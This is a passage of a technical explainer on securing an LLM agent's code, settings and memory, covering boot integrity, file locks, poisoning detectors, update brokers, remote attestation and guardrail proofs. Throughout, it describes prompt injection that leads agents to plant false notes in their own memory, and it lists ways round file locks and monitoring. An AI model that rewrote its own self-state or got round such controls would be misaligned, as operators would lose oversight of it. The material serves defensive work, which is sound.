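| IMA appraisal with a signature | When a program first opens the file | The signature no longer matches and later reads fail, unless another rule blocks the write first |
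| IMA appraisal with a stored hash | When a program first opens the file | Linux stores the new hash and accepts the change |
| IMA measurement | When a program first opens the file | Linux can record the new hash but blocks nothing |

The Linux kernel documentation's *Integrity Policy Enforcement (IPE)* design notes explain why IPE's developers chose dm-verity over IMA for a locked-down system. IMA relied on labels attached to files to determine which data files needed checking, and someone who edited the disk offline could erase those labels. A malicious disk could also return the genuine file when IMA hashed it and different contents when the program ran. dm-verity catches this because it checks blocks as they arrive from the disk. It also doesn't have to read a whole file before use, and it needs only one signature for the entire volume.

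File-by-file checks are more practical for small changes to a server. To fix one line of the runtime in a read-only image, the firm has to build a new image, sign it and probably restart the server. With individual signatures, it can sign and replace one file. But someone has to sign all the other files too. Linux distributors sign most of their packages but usually not the individual files inside, so according to the IPE guide, using IPE on general-purpose computers is a long way off. The guide recommends it for machines with a fixed function, where the owner supplies all the software.

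The firm's server could be such a machine, because it has one job and its owner can decide what software that job needs. A read-only image therefore seems the better choice for the runtime, provided the assistant does not install its own tools. If it does, the firm needs a separate writable area for them, which the image does not protect.

### Old versions with valid signatures

An old release of the runtime still has a valid signature, so an attacker who can write to the disk may reinstall it and exploit a flaw that the firm has already fixed.

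One defence is to add old releases to the deny list, but the firmware has limited space for the list. The NSA reports that when the BlackLotus malware appeared, the hashes that needed blocking would not fit in the memory available on many devices.

A version counter takes up almost no space. It stores the lowest release number the device will accept, and the boot code refuses any release with a lower number. The device raises the stored number after an update. The counter has to be in hardware that can only count upwards, because otherwise someone with root access could set it back.

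IPE does not use such hardware to protect its own policies. A running kernel rejects attempts to replace a policy with an older version, but it does not save the minimum version between starts, so the minimum returns to 0.0.0. The Linux kernel documentation advises system builders to load the newest policy as soon as possible after each start, to shorten the time in which an attacker could load an old one.

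The firm's counter should cover the kernel and the image together. If the signed kernel command line contains the root hash, an old image will not work with the new kernel, but an attacker could restore the old kernel and the old image together.

Rollback protection also makes repairs harder. If a new release breaks the assistant after the counter has gone up, the firm can't return to the previous one. The firm could wait a week before raising the counter, but during that week an attacker could also return to the previous release. Recording is more flexible, because a checker that receives IMA's measurements can detect that a server is running an approved but outdated program, and the firm can then decide what to do.

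### Code that changes after loading

Once every check has passed, the runtime starts, opens its settings file, and sends the contents of the instruction and memory files to the model provider with the first support email. If a stranger's email added a line to the memory file last week, the first model call includes that line.

Once the runtime's code is loaded into the server's memory, IMA doesn't detect changes to that copy, and dm-verity checks data only as it is read from the disk. The IPE guide also places attacks on the kernel itself outside IPE's scope. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the running kernel or runtime can therefore change how the agent works without altering any file on the image.

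Measuring the agent's files at start would not close this gap, because the change comes later. Restarting the server every night would limit how long the change lasts, since the restart clears the altered code from memory and the server loads the genuine code again. The assistant would lose little of what it has learned, because its notes are on disk, but a poisoned note would also survive the restart.

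### Signed interpreters and unsigned scripts

To the kernel, a runtime written in Python is a text file that the Python interpreter reads. IPE cannot verify a script passed to an interpreter this way, so a signed copy of Python will run an unsigned script. The read-only image solves the problem for the runtime's own scripts, because dm-verity checks every block, whatever it contains. The image doesn't cover a script that the agent saves in its working folder and then runs.

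Linux kernel documentation's *Executability check* (2024) describes how an interpreter can check whether the kernel would allow a file to run as a program. Mickaël Salaün wrote part of the feature in December 2024, and it entered Linux in version 6.14, according to the kernel's *History log of /linux/Documentation/userspace-api/check_exec.rst*. It helps only if the interpreter's developers have added the check, and even then the default is to run every script whatever the result.

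An administrator can change that default with two settings. Under the first, interpreters should run only script files that pass the check. Under the second, they should reject commands that arrive as text instead of in a file. With only the file restriction on, the firm's assistant could still pass the contents of a forbidden script to the shell as a command. With both on, it would lose most of its command-line tool, because it uses that tool by composing commands and passing them to the shell. The firm could give it a few approved scripts instead, such as one that restarts the web shop.

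Measuring the agent's files at startup would cover the scripts that already exist, with little extra work if they change only with updates. It can't cover scripts the agent writes later, so the firm would have to forbid those, and the agent could no longer build tools for new kinds of job.

### Instructions, settings and memory

IPE's current rules cover running programs and loading things such as kernel modules and firmware, but not ordinary reads of data files. Its designers note that no realistic system could verify every read, so someone has to choose which of the agent's text files Linux should check.

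Measuring or appraising the instruction and settings files would close most of the gap. The firm could sign both and have IMA block any version without a valid signature. IMA would check whenever the runtime opened one of these files, so it would also catch changes made after start-up. Each edit would need a new signature, which is acceptable for files that change a few times a year. The signing key has to be on another machine, and the runtime must stop when it can't read its instructions.

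The signature covers a file's contents but not its name. Suppose the firm has also signed instructions for its wholesale desk, with a higher refund limit. Someone able to rename files could replace the ordinary instructions with these, and appraisal would still succeed. IMA's measurements include the name, so a checker could notice the swap.

Nobody can sign the memory file in advance, so the firm is left with IMA's stored-hash option, which accepts a poisoned note as readily as a good one. The option still has some value when the firm combines it with the Extended Verification Module (EVM), which protects the stored hash with a secret key. The TPM can protect that key, so Linux could detect if someone removed the disk and edited the memory file on another computer.

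Measuring the memory file at start would record which version the assistant loaded, which could help an investigator later, but it wouldn't show whether the notes were true. IMA logs a violation if a program reads a file while another has it open for writing, because the contents may change during the measurement. An assistant that takes notes all day could fill the log with such violations. If the firm required a known hash at every start, it would have to restore an approved copy each time, and the assistant would forget whatever it had learned since the last approval.

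### Tools that arrive later

Measurements taken at startup don't cover a package that the assistant installs afterwards. The package would be measured at the next restart, but by then the assistant may have used it for weeks. A rule that allows only signed programs to run would block an unsigned compiled tool immediately, and an interpreter that enforces the kernel's decision could do the same for a script. The assistant would then have to wait for a person to inspect and sign each new tool. That seems reasonable for the firm, which needs three tools, but it would defeat the purpose of an agent meant to equip itself for unfamiliar work.

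Some tools run on another company's server, and the firm's machine holds only an address and a description. Measuring those would show whether someone had pointed the assistant to a different server, but not whether the software at the same address had changed.

### A model on another company's servers

The firm can measure the settings file that names the model, but not the model's weights, which never reach the firm's server. If the provider replaces the model and keeps the name, every measurement on the firm's machine stays the same. Only evidence from the provider's own hardware could show which model is running, and the firm cannot produce that evidence.

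A firm that runs its own model can lock the weights much as it locks the runtime, so that they change only when someone installs a new version. A hash tree lets the server check these large files piece by piece as it loads them. The agent could still learn by writing notes, but it could not learn by retraining its own weights unless the firm approved and installed each new set.

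## Keeping memory and settings from being rewritten

The firm can put the runtime in a signed read-only image, but the assistant writes to its memory all day, and the operator edits the settings and instructions a few times a year. To protect these files, the firm has to control who can write to the storage that holds them. The available locks differ mainly in who can remove them.

### Storage locks, from weak to strong

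File permissions are the weakest protection. On Linux, a file's owner can change its permissions, so the assistant can remove a read-only mark from any file it owns. If root owns the file, the assistant can't remove the mark. But Linux treats deleting or renaming a file as a change to its folder, so an assistant that can write to the folder can replace a file it can't edit.

On Linux, the immutable flag can protect an agent's memory and settings files. According to the manual page *chattr(1)*, nobody can delete, rename or write to a file that has the flag, and only root or a process with the CAP_LINUX_IMMUTABLE privilege can clear it. The flag doesn't stop a program that already has the file open for writing, so a firm running an agent should set it before the agent's runtime starts.

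AppArmor and Landlock are parts of the Linux kernel that restrict individual programs, whatever the file permissions allow. An administrator writes AppArmor rules, and Arch Linux's *apparmor_parser* notes that loading them into the kernel requires a special privilege. A program uses Landlock to restrict itself. Salaün's *Landlock* (2026) explains that the program can add restrictions later but never remove them, and that every program it starts inherits them. To get around the restrictions, an attacker would have to get the runtime restarted without them or use a program they don't cover.

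Recent versions of Landlock can also stop a process from using privileges it already holds, so even an assistant running as root could be unable to clear the immutable flag. Many containers use OverlayFS, which merges several folders into one view. A Landlock rule on one of the underlying folders does not restrict the merged view.

The firm could also keep its settings on a small partition and mount it (attach it to the folder tree) as read-only. *mount(2)* says that mounting requires administrator privileges, so the assistant's ordinary account can't make the partition writable again, but root can. GNU C Library's *Mount, Unmount, Remount* notes that even root can't do this if a switch on the device itself makes it read-only.

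Some flash chips have a pin that does the same job. Chromium's *Write protection* describes how Chromebooks use it to protect the first firmware that runs. While the pin is active, the chip rejects changes to the protected region, even from an attacker who controls the operating system. On older models, a person had to open the case and remove a screw to turn off the protection. On newer ones, a separate security chip controls the pin, and turning it off still takes time and requires someone to be physically present.

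flashrom's *Firmware updates vs SPI write-protection*, which covers ordinary mainboards, explains that the write-protect pin locks a software setting that marks which regions to protect. A machine can leave the factory with the pin active and the setting off, so someone checking a server should confirm that both are on. These flash chips normally hold firmware, and no published agent appears to keep its instructions on one.

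Write-once object storage moves the lock to another company's machines. In AWS's compliance mode, nobody can shorten a lock once it is in place. But an ordinary delete request still succeeds. It leaves the locked version intact and adds a "delete marker" as the current version, so a runtime that requests the current instructions finds none. The firm can avoid this by having the runtime request one specific version and stop if that version is unavailable. The version's identifier then needs protection too, for example in the read-only image.

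Replay-protected flash is a small area in the storage chips of many phones and other devices. Anyone can read the area, but it accepts a write only with a valid keyed hash, which nobody can compute without a secret key. *Keyless Entry* (Fukami and Buurke, 2025) explains that the key goes into the chip once and that a trusted execution environment (TEE) usually holds the other copy. The chip also rejects a recording of an earlier valid write, which makes the area suitable for version counters. Because the host and the storage share one key, the SD Association, in *Replay Protected Memory Block (RPMB)*, expects manufacturers to use the feature mainly in products that pair specific cards with specific hosts. Fukami and Buurke overwrote the area without the key on two of the three chips they studied, but they needed physical access to the chip.

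| Lock | Who can lift it | Possible use on the firm's server |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only permission | The file's owner or root | Keeping the assistant out of folders it does not own |
| Immutable flag | Root | Settings and instructions between edits |
| AppArmor | Root | Limits on the assistant and the programs it starts |
| Landlock | Nobody while the process runs | The same limits, without needing root to set them up |
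| Read-only mount | Root | A partition for settings and instructions |
| Write-protect pin | Someone with physical access, sometimes with the owner's authorisation | Firmware |
| Compliance mode | Nobody before the lock expires, except by closing the account | Backups |
| Replay-protected flash | Whoever holds the key | A counter or hash that shows whether someone has restored old files |

### Testing the locks on an agent's files

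In a study that first appeared in July 2026, Chen and colleagues tested how well Linux can protect an agent's self-state. They assume that prompt injection has already succeeded. The attacker controls what the agent does but has no other access to the machine, so every harmful write comes from the agent's own unprivileged account. They trust the kernel, the monitoring tools and the backup storage. Their threat model excludes attackers who have direct access to the host, attack through suppliers, or control the defences as well as the agent.

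The researchers classify attacks by the part of self-state they target, the method and the size of the change. The methods are altering text, adding text, deleting content and making a file unreadable. Sizes range from a whole file down to four bytes or fewer, which is enough to switch an option on or off. This gives 23 kinds of attack: nine on memory, nine on instructions and five on settings. The researchers also describe attacks that spread a change over many small writes, but did not test them.

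The researchers carried out 55 attack runs on a small agent modelled on OpenClaw. In 35 of them, malicious text in a message, a file or a tool's output led the model to make a lasting change. In the other 20, the researchers made the change themselves from the agent's account. Those 20 runs are a fair way to test a defence, but they don't show that anyone could get a model to make those changes.

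To test the locks, they tried six operations on the agent's main memory file and checked the file's state after each one.

| Control | Operations it blocked | Operations that still worked |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only permission, agent owns the file | Overwriting, appending, truncating | Replacing the file, deleting it, restoring write permission and then overwriting |
| Read-only permission, root owns the file | Overwriting, appending, truncating, restoring write permission | Replacing the file, deleting it |
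| Immutable flag | All six | None |
| AppArmor | All six | None |
| Landlock | All six | None |

An administrator who tested only direct edits would have concluded that all five controls worked.

In a second test, the agent's account attempted two writes, one simulating an attack and one approved by the operator. The immutable flag, AppArmor and Landlock blocked both. Blocking approved writes does little harm for settings and instructions, because the operator can unlock the file, edit it and lock it again. That doesn't work for memory, because the assistant needs to save notes when nobody is there to unlock the file.

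The test covered a single file, so it doesn't rule out other routes on other systems. Still, it gives no reason to think a stricter file lock would help with memory. In the abstract of an earlier version of their study, Chen and colleagues called a combination of access control, detection and backups effective against most kinds of attack. They no longer draw that conclusion in the current version.

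### When a good write looks like a bad one

Suppose the firm's accounts department tells the assistant how one customer pays, and the assistant saves the note "Hartley Ltd pays by invoice". Later a fraudster persuades it by email to save the false note "Mercers Ltd pays by invoice". Both writes come from the same account and add 27 bytes to the same file, and a file lock gets no other information that could distinguish them.

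Chen and colleagues state the problem formally. Let π(x) be everything a control learns about an attempted write x, and let D be the rule that it applies, so that its decision is D(π(x)). If a is the attacker's write, ℓ is a legitimate one, and

π(a) = π(ℓ),

then

D(π(a)) = D(π(ℓ)).

The control receives the same input for both writes, so it must allow both or refuse both, however sophisticated its rule is. For the same reason, a detector must give both writes the same score.

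The researchers don't claim that every attack looks like a legitimate action. If the assistant never has a reason to delete its instruction file, a control can refuse all deletions of that file without blocking any legitimate action. It can also refuse all writes to any file that the assistant never needs to change.

The argument also depends on what information the control receives. A control that reads the text has more evidence to use, but the note about Mercers is an ordinary sentence whose only fault is that it's false. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) tested this kind of poisoning by adding false statements to an established memory benchmark. It expresses doubt that any better detector would work if it looked only at the content.

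### Catching bad writes afterwards

If a lock cannot separate the two notes, the firm might allow both and look for signs of an attack later. Chen and colleagues tested nine detectors on the attack runs and on 60 normal runs kept out of the training data. The last column below shows how many alerts a firm would get from 100 normal sessions if the same rates held, with the study's 95% intervals in brackets.

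| Detector | Attacks caught | Normal runs flagged | Alerts per 100 normal sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE, which compares files before and after | 52 of 55 | 32 of 60 | 53 (33–73) |
| Falco, which applies rules to system events | 43 of 55 | 21 of 60 | 35 (20–48) |
| STIDE, which looks for unfamiliar sequences of system calls | 55 of 55 | 58 of 60 | 97 (92–100) |
| UNICORN, which looks for unusual links between programs and files | 35 of 41 | 35 of 47 | 74 (54–92) |
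| Size and timing of writes, all work together | 19 of 23 | 10 of 60 | 17 (5–32) |
| Size and timing, by type of work | 20 of 23 | 7 of 60 | 12 (0–27) |
| Logistic regression | 15 of 23 | 7 of 60 | 12 (5–20) |
| CART, a decision tree | 15 of 23 | 3 of 60 | 5 (0–13) |
| FIGS, a sum of small trees | 13 of 23 | 3 of 60 | 5 (0–13) |

Of the 60 normal runs, AIDE flagged all 32 that changed the agent's files and none of the 28 that did not. It was therefore detecting file changes, which most attacks also make.

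CART raised far fewer false alarms, but the last five detectors work only on writes whose size the researchers could measure. Only 23 of the 55 attacks involved such a write. CART caught 15 of those 23, which is 27% of all 55 attacks.

Suppose the firm's assistant runs 100 sessions a day and an attacker succeeds in one of them. AIDE would probably flag the attack, along with about 53 harmless sessions. At three minutes per alert, someone would spend more than two and a half hours a day to find one bad note. With CART, the same person would check about five false alarms a day, but on most days would get no alert about the attack.

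The firm shouldn't plan its staffing around these figures. The 60 normal runs came from only 20 scenarios, each repeated three times, and the researchers chose the four types of work for contrast, not as a sample of how people use agents. They expect the trade-off, but not the same rates, to appear on other systems. CART's 27% also depends on the study's mix of attacks, which may differ from real attacks.

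The monitoring was much better at reconstructing events. In 21 attack runs and 21 matched normal runs, Linux records always showed which file had changed and that the agent had changed it. For 13 of the pairs, the researchers could also check whether the write was linked to a file the agent had read earlier. They found a link in 12 of the 13 attack runs and in all 13 normal runs. So the records would help the firm find out when the note about Mercers appeared, but they wouldn't have singled it out beforehand.

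### What hardware changes

Chen and colleagues trust the kernel, which recent events show is a strong assumption. In March 2026, Qualys' *CrackArmor* (2026) disclosed a group of flaws in AppArmor, one of the controls that had blocked all six operations. Ubuntu's *AppArmor vulnerability fixes available* lists nine flaws, all of which can be exploited by an ordinary local user, such as an agent with a command line. Depending on the flaw, that user could remove security controls or become root.

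Hardware locks reduce this dependence. If the firm kept its settings on a device with a physical write-protect switch, the assistant could not change the stored copy, even if it exploited a new flaw in AppArmor or gained root access. The firm would still need a sound kernel to pass the genuine text to the runtime, so there is reason to combine the switch with secure boot.

For memory, the look-alike argument still applies when hardware enforces the limits. A write-protected device blocks both the note about Hartley and the one about Mercers. Object storage checks the credentials on the request, which are the same for both notes. With replay-protected flash, the trusted component that holds the key would compute a valid keyed hash for either note if the runtime requested one. In each case the control has no more information about the note than the kernel had, and often less.

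Hardware can spare the firm from having to trust the kernel and the administrator, at least for stored copies. For the agent's memory, someone still has to find a way to give the control more information, or give the agent a different way to save what it learns.

### Backups the agent cannot reach

A backup system can save good and bad notes alike, because a person can decide later which version to restore. Chen and colleagues compared backups kept in the agent's own account with those kept in a separate, protected account. Both worked when the attack damaged only the agent's files, but only the protected backups survived when the attack also destroyed every backup it could reach. In further tests, they restored exact copies of the files after eight different attacks.

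Compliance mode would suit the firm's backups. Each night's copy would be a separate locked version, and an attacker with root on the server could add bad copies but not remove the good ones. The lock should last longer than a poisoned note is likely to go unnoticed, which may be months.

Restoring an agent's memory requires choosing a backup that predates the false note. Last night's may already contain it, and going back to March may lose hundreds of true notes. The researchers measured how many parts of its self-state an agent changed in a normal session, and the average ranged from 0.15 for coding work to 2.09 for operations work. They did not estimate how much a restore would lose over several weeks, because an agent often changes the same file many times and a restore undoes those changes together.

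Removing only the false note would be less disruptive, but the study did not test selective repair or how to restore several related files consistently. Tallam's small experiment suggests that consistent restoration matters, because restoring the self-description alone left much of the changed behaviour in place. The agent also followed its restored self-description less closely than before, with a score of 3.6, down from 7.0. If an attacker's changes to the firm's instruction file had been in place for a month, the firm would need to review that month's notes as well.

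### Separating files by how often they must change

The simplest improvement is to keep files that the assistant must change separate from files it should never change. Salaün recommends something similar for Landlock, with read-only and writable folders side by side instead of one inside the other. The firm could put settings, instructions and the schedule of recurring jobs in a read-only folder, and memory in a writable one.

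Locking an agent's settings isn't always easy. In the OpenClaw layout that Chen and colleagues used, the schedule is in a text file called HEARTBEAT.md, which looks much like a file of notes. One of their four types of work also included changes to the agent's own configuration, which a locked settings folder would interfere with.

*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* treats the notes an agent keeps for its current task as a separate kind of file. The runtime limits how long these notes last and gives them little authority, and they may not contain future tool calls, permission changes or rules for later sessions. If a malicious email gets into the assistant's notes on a refund, its influence should end with that refund unless the assistant copies it somewhere more permanent.

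Separation protects the files but not necessarily the behaviour they are supposed to control. Suppose the instruction file sets a refund limit of 50 euros, and an attacker adds a false memory that the manager has raised it to 500. The instruction file is intact, but the model receives both texts and may follow the newer one. The firm should therefore put the limit in the settings and have the runtime check it whenever the assistant requests a refund.

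### Append-only memory

Linux has a flag that lets programs add to the end of a file but not rewrite what is already there. As with the immutable flag, only root or a process with the right privilege can clear it. With this flag set on its notes file, the assistant could keep taking notes, but an attacker working through the assistant could not alter or erase the old ones.

*Safety Does Not Compose* (2026) describes a stronger version, in which each entry has a tag that depends on everything before it:

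h_j = HMAC_k(j ‖ e_j ‖ h_{j−1})

Here e_j is entry number j, h_{j−1} is the previous entry's tag, and HMAC_k is a keyed hash with the secret key k. If someone changes the fifth entry, its tag no longer matches, and if they remove it, the sixth entry's tag no longer matches. Nobody can compute a new matching tag without the key, so the assistant's account must not be able to read it.

Removing entries from the end is harder to notice, because the remaining chain is still valid. Someone could also replace the whole log with last month's copy. To detect either change, the firm would need to keep the latest tag somewhere else, ideally in replay-protected flash if the server has any.

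But an append-only log keeps poisoned entries along with true ones. Three of the nine kinds of memory attack in the study by Chen and colleagues only add text, which the log permits. An attacker who wants to get rid of an old note could also add a new one that "corrects" it. The runtime can't ignore corrections, because customers do change how they pay. The log also keeps personal data that a customer may have a legal right to have erased.

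*Safety Does Not Compose* acknowledges that checking the chain would reveal tampering but would not keep a bad entry away from the model, so its design adds rules about what the agent recalls. The runtime loads only a limited number of recent trusted entries and leaves out the agent's summaries of its own steps, which could carry a mistake from one step to the next. If the system later marks an entry as less trustworthy, the entry stays in the log but the runtime stops loading it. The agent's work on a step must also pass a series of checks before any of it enters memory. All of these rules depend on something other than the log to recognise bad entries.

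### An update broker

Chen and colleagues conclude that permission to change self-state should be a security decision separate from the agent's access to files. They suggest three ways to do this, none of which they built or tested: a trusted update broker, set periods in which updates may happen, or different authority for different kinds of file.

With a broker, the firm would remove the assistant's write access to its long-term memory. To save a note, the assistant would send a proposal to the broker, a small program running under another account, which would check the proposal and either write it to the memory file or reject it. File locks would then become useful again. Because the assistant would no longer have a legitimate reason to write to the file directly, the kernel could refuse every write from the assistant's account and accept those from the broker's.

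This moves the look-alike problem to the broker. A broker that accepts every proposal only adds a step. It has to use information that is unavailable to a file lock and that the assistant can't make up.

The rules in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* are a partial answer. The model can propose a memory but cannot approve it, and the runtime decides which forms of entry are acceptable, regardless of how the model describes the note. When the runtime loads the trusted memory, it puts only a fixed selection of the contents into the prompt. The firm's broker could accept only entries with a customer's name and one of three payment methods, which would leave no room for hidden instructions, but "Mercers Ltd, invoice" would still pass.

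A person could catch that one if there weren't too many to check. The agents in the study by Chen and colleagues wrote to their own files an average of 1.28 times per session, so 100 sessions a day would produce about 128 proposals if that average held. Few people would read the last 50 carefully. The firm could ask for approval only when a note affects money or trust, such as payment terms or a new contact, and let the broker accept the rest.

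*PerMIT* (2026) proposes a memory system with computer-checked proofs of what such approval can do. It stores each item in a block that nobody can alter and labels the block by its source, such as text the user typed, untrusted material or something the agent wrote. A user can promote an untrusted item by confirming it. The agent receives a reference to the block, which it can pass to a tool, but not the block's contents. The firm's assistant could, for example, put a delivery address from an email on a shipping label without reading it, so an instruction hidden in the address would not reach the model.

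The proof that the agent's actions are safe assumes that a user who accepts an item intends exactly that item. A tired employee can violate this assumption, and *PerMIT* notes that a language model standing in for the user can too.

The broker is a program on the server, and anyone with root access can replace it or write to the memory file directly. The firm could start the broker from the read-only image and check its code along with the runtime's. Running it on another machine or in a TEE would protect better against someone with root access to the server.

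### Signed and origin-marked entries

A system can also give the control more information by attaching it to each memory entry. In *SMSR* (2026), a trusted service tags every legitimate memory write with a keyed hash of the content, the session and the time. The runtime ignores entries without a valid tag. This protects against someone who edits the memory store without going through the service, for instance by connecting the disk to another computer.

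Tagging doesn't stop a hijacked assistant from saving a note in the ordinary way, because the service will tag that note too. *SMSR* adds a second step for notes that get through. The system runs the model several times, each time with a random selection of the matching notes, and uses the majority result. A single planted note then affects only some of the runs. This requires several model calls for each answer, and a patient attacker could plant more than one note.

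Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, tested how well signatures alone protect an agent's memory. They used six pairs of banking tasks and a deliberately vulnerable way of passing tool outputs to the agent. An agent with only signatures failed on all six, as did an agent with no defence. Their own system signs entries and keeps them in an append-only log, but it also records which earlier entries influenced each new one. If a strong link leads back to an untrusted source, the system treats the new entry as untrusted too. With these records, none of the attacks succeeded. The test was small, however, and the protection holds only while the system's estimate of each influence stays above a threshold.

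Tracking influence matters because an agent usually writes notes in its own words. When it reads an untrusted web page and saves a summary, the summary appears to come from the agent. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) calls this laundering. A control that checks only the note's text or its immediate author will not detect it. Under the paper's rule, only a trusted party may raise an entry's standing, and untrusted data may never be used to corroborate itself. A second email from the fraudster confirming that Mercers pays by invoice should therefore not raise the standing of that entry.

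*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) takes a note's origin from the platform's records, regardless of any source given in the note. Before the agent acts, the system checks whether the memories behind the action have enough authority for its level of risk. This fits the rest of the firm's setup because the runtime records which email the assistant had open when it wrote a note, and the boot checks can protect the runtime.

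Knowing an entry's origin protects the agent only if the system uses that information well. *Utility Under Attack* tested a milder approach, which added a bonus to the scores of entries from trusted origins when the agent searched its memory, and found it statistically indistinguishable from no defence. The bonus could offset a similarity gap of at most 0.175, while the false statements gained 0.32 because their author had phrased them like the questions the agent would ask. The paper concludes that no setting of the bonus would have worked in the conditions it measured. A fixed rule about what an untrusted entry may be used for doesn't have this weakness, because better phrasing doesn't change where the entry came from.

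Such a rule has a drawback for the firm, because most of what the assistant learns about customers comes from their emails. If Hartley had announced its payment terms by email, the true note about them would be marked untrusted, just like the false one about Mercers. The assistant could use either note to draft a polite reply, but it would have to check the order database or ask an employee before sending goods on credit.

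## Proving the agent's state, and releasing keys and tools only on that proof

Suppose the firm's payment company will let the assistant issue refunds, but only from a server that runs the approved runtime with the approved settings. The payment company can't inspect the server, and a modified runtime could report the same version as a genuine one. With remote attestation, the server's hardware reports what software is running, so the payment company can refuse refunds from a server whose software has changed.

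### The steps of a remote attestation

*RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues) divides the work among three roles. The attester is the machine that produces evidence about itself. The verifier judges that evidence, and the relying party uses the verifier's result to decide what the machine may do. Here the firm's server is the attester and the payment company is the relying party. The verifier could be a program the payment company runs or a separate service it trusts.

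With a TPM, the exchange goes like this:

1. The verifier sends the server a nonce, a random number that nobody could have predicted.
2. The server passes the nonce to its TPM and asks for a quote. The chip signs the nonce together with the values in its registers, using a key that stays inside the chip.
3. The server sends back the quote and the log of its start-up measurements.
4. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce. It then recomputes the register values from the log and confirms that they agree with the quote, a relationship that *TPMSpy* (2026) sets out.
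5. The verifier compares the measurements with reference values, which are the ones it expects from approved software.
6. The relying party receives the result and allows or refuses the refund.

With n for the nonce, k for the TPM's signing key and H for the hash function, the quote is roughly

Sign_k(H(PCR_0 ‖ … ‖ PCR_7) ‖ n)

Someone who controls the server can edit the log, because the log itself isn't signed, but the values recomputed from it would then differ from the signed ones. They could also save a quote before changing the software and send it later. The verifier would reject that quote because it would contain an old nonce.

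In *Proof of Cloud* (2025), a quote over these eight registers took about 0.55 seconds on a physical TPM. This is fast enough for a check every hour or before every refund. If the assistant made 2,000 tool calls a day and each needed its own quote, the quotes would take the chip about 18 minutes a day and delay every call by about half a second.

The verifier also needs evidence that the key belongs to a real TPM. This is usually a certificate from the manufacturer, which shows that the chip is genuine but not that it is in the firm's server. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that wants to admit only the laptops it owns, not every healthy laptop from the same maker. The payment company should record the key of the firm's own TPM when the firm signs up, so that an attacker cannot answer with a quote from another healthy machine.

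The server's evidence can reach the verifier in two ways. In the "background-check" model, the server sends its evidence to the payment company, which forwards it to the verifier. In the "passport" model, the server sends its evidence directly to the verifier, gets back a signed result, and shows that result to any service that requires it. A passport saves work if the assistant uses a dozen services, but each service has to set a limit on how old a result can be. For refunds, the background check seems better because the payment company can require a new nonce each time.

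### TPM quotes and TEE reports

A TPM quote covers how a whole machine started. Even if every value in it is correct, an administrator with root can still read the runtime's working memory. A TEE report covers what was loaded into one protected virtual machine, and root on the host should be unable to read that machine's memory.

AMD's version is called SEV-SNP. As the hypervisor (the program that manages virtual machines) loads a protected machine, a security processor on the chip hashes each page of memory. According to *Parma* (2023), the signed report contains the final hash, along with 256 bits that the hypervisor can set at launch and 512 bits that the software inside can supply with each request. The software can use those 512 bits for a nonce or the hash of a particular reply.

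Intel's version, TDX, has one register for the machine's initial contents and four that work much like a TPM's, according to *Intel TDX Demystified* (2023). The protected machine can use those four to record software that starts later, including its kernel. So a TEE still needs measured boot to show the checker what started inside it after launch.

Many cloud servers have a virtual TPM, software that does the chip's job. Its quotes are only as trustworthy as whatever protects that software. *Remote attestation of SEV-SNP confidential VMs using e-vTPMs* (2023) notes that the hypervisor managed Google's virtual TPM at the time, and that several research designs had moved the virtual TPM into a TEE. At Amazon, the hypervisor signs the evidence. AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents* says that the two registers normally used for the earliest boot code always hold constant values, so that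 AWS can update that code safely. Customers therefore get no evidence about that code and have to trust AWS.

| | TPM quote from the firm's own server | Report from an AMD TEE | Document from an AWS cloud server |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Firmware, bootloader and kernel, and more if Linux continues measuring | The initial contents of one virtual machine | The customer's system image, but not AWS's early boot code |
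| What signs it | A key in the TPM | A key in the processor | AWS's hypervisor |
| Whom the checker must trust | The makers of the TPM and of the first firmware code | AMD | AWS |
| Can root on the host read the agent's working memory? | Yes | No, if the TEE works as designed | Root on the customer's server can |

The firm can check its own server with a TPM quote because it trusts its administrator. The payment company may not trust that administrator, so it has a reason to ask for a TEE.

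### Proof that a guardrail ran

A guardrail is a program that checks an agent's inputs, outputs or tool calls and can block them. Users of a company's agent can't see whether the guardrail it advertises is switched on. Jin, Duan and colleagues built a system that lets the developer prove that the guardrail is on without revealing the agent (*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, 2026).

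In one implementation, an OpenClaw agent ran in an AWS Nitro Enclave, a trusted execution environment (TEE) in Amazon's cloud. The enclave starts with an open-source wrapper program that contains the guardrail. The hardware platform hashes the wrapper and guardrail before the wrapper loads the developer's private agent. All of the agent's inputs and outputs pass through the wrapper, and its tool calls can too.

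When a user sends a message x, the wrapper runs the agent under the guardrail and gets a reply r. It then requests a signed document that contains the hash of the wrapper, m, and the hash of the conversation, d = H(x ‖ r). The user checks AWS's signature and recomputes m from the published code and d from the conversation. If the signature is valid and both hashes match, the reply came from that wrapper, whose public code always applies the guardrail before it requests a document.

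Jin and colleagues deliberately left the agent out of the hash m because developers regard their prompts as trade secrets. If the firm used this system, it could delete the refund rules from the assistant's instruction file and every later proof would still be valid.

The researchers simulated tampering by changing a line of the guardrail's code in 10 runs, a random byte of the signed document in 100 runs and the reply in another 100. The user's check detected the tampering every time. These runs test whether the software handles hashes and signatures correctly, but not whether an agent could break out of the wrapper or whether anyone could attack the enclave itself.

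| Step | Ordinary server | Enclave | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety check by Llama Guard 3 | 421 ms | 547 ms | 30% |
| Writing the reply, safety test | 2,050 ms | 2,828 ms | 38% |
| Fact check by Loki | 15,964 ms | 20,408 ms | 28% |
| Writing the reply, fact test | 1,930 ms | 2,408 ms | 25% |
| Producing the signed document | – | 98 ms | – |
| Checking it on the user's side | – | 5 ms | – |

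The delays varied a lot between messages, so the percentages are approximate. A support customer would hardly notice an extra second. The cost matters more to a small firm than the delay does. The enclave needed a server at $0.192 an hour, while an ordinary small server that can run OpenClaw costs $0.0104. Over a 730-hour month, that is about $140 instead of $7.60. Most of the difference is due to the enclave having to hold a whole Linux system in memory.

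On a public set of toxic chat messages, Llama Guard 3 had a recall of 0.54 for unsafe content, so it missed 46 of every 100 unsafe examples. With this system, each miss would have come with a valid proof. Llama Guard 3's precision was 0.59, so about four in ten of its warnings were false alarms. The guardrail has to be open source for the proof to work, so a dishonest developer can look for replies that get past it before going online. Jin and colleagues say nobody should advertise the proof as proof of safety.

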